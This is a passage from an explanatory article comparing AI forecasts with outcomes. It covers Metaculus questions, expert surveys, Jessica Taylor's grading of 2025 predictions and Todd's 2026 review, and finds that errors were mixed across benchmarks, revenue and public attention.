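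The errors balanced overall because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but that error could have been due to chance.

Prieto suggests that AI may advance surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. But some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. One measure of computing power came from a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics processors, the chips that most AI uses. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. A wrong forecast on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the forecaster understands AI.

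The forecasts weren't especially accurate either, although the tournament offered prizes. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The community averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Prieto found no clear common cause behind the largest misses, and none resembled the Minerva case, in which a paper released on the last day changed the result.

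A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which Prieto cites, found weak, inconclusive evidence that users had expected too much progress. Prieto also examined 34 Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by the site's leading forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias.

All of this evidence is fairly old. Most of the questions in the 2019 set came due before or shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results are a poor guide to how forecasters did in 2025, but they are evidence against the claim that people always underestimate AI.

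Surveys of researchers show a similar split between subjects. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, their forecasts were reasonably calibrated overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language. In a second survey, a few months before ChatGPT came out in 2022, the experts thought AI was still years away from writing an essay for a high-school history class, but it could do so within months. A record of only language benchmarks leaves out the fields where experts were too optimistic.

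Public predictions about 2025 overestimated AI more often than they underestimated it. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a dozen predictions made between 2023 and 2025, and only one, Taylor's own, had clearly underestimated AI. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged Amodei's prediction false in the relevant sense.

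One of the predictions, from a Twitter user, was a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%, so the forecast was 37.8 points too high. Hypermind's first forecast for MATH was too low by almost the same amount.

Taylor's dozen predictions are a convenience sample from people who chose to make predictions publicly, so we can learn about bold public claims from them but very little about typical forecasters.

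### Todd's review of the last 18 months

Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2026. He judged that almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd's examples from LEAP include FrontierMath, on which AI reached 94% in September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel and had forecast 97% for 2030. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight correct answers on a set of 15 hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33%, or five correct answers. The forecasts were too low on either figure.

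Todd also looked at forecasts of AI revenue and economic effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. They were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, may have been too high, though he thinks the result will be within his interval.

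Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than the general direction of the errors. Company leaders made public statements, while superforecasters answered LEAP's questions, so the groups weren't forecasting the same things. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on two LEAP questions that both groups answered, about ForecastBench and eight-hour software tasks. Todd was also writing before the end of 2026, so he could already count forecasts for that date as too low but couldn't yet count any as too high.

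Whether the predictions were "slightly too optimistic" also depends on how one measures a delay. Todd says anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. A six-month prediction that comes true after 18 months is a year late, but it has taken three times as long as predicted. Todd would call it roughly right, while Taylor would mark it false at six months.

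This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two reviews. Aidan McLau, one of the people Taylor graded, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so Taylor marked the prediction false. OpenAI's announcement came about nine months after that deadline and about 28 years before the conference researchers' median date. McLau is among the people who expected too much if predictions are graded on whether they came true on time, but McLau's forecast was far closer to the announcement date than the researchers' was.

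The errors also depended on the subject of the question and the period. Respondents to the AI Digest survey came close on most benchmarks but thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%, so they overestimated public attention by a factor of three. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of two. Prieto's idea that effects outside the laboratory lag behind benchmarks therefore still fits public opinion but no longer fits revenue.

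A single document can contain forecasts that are too high and others that are too low. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster overall progress than occurred. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the actual pace from about 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress took about 16 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.
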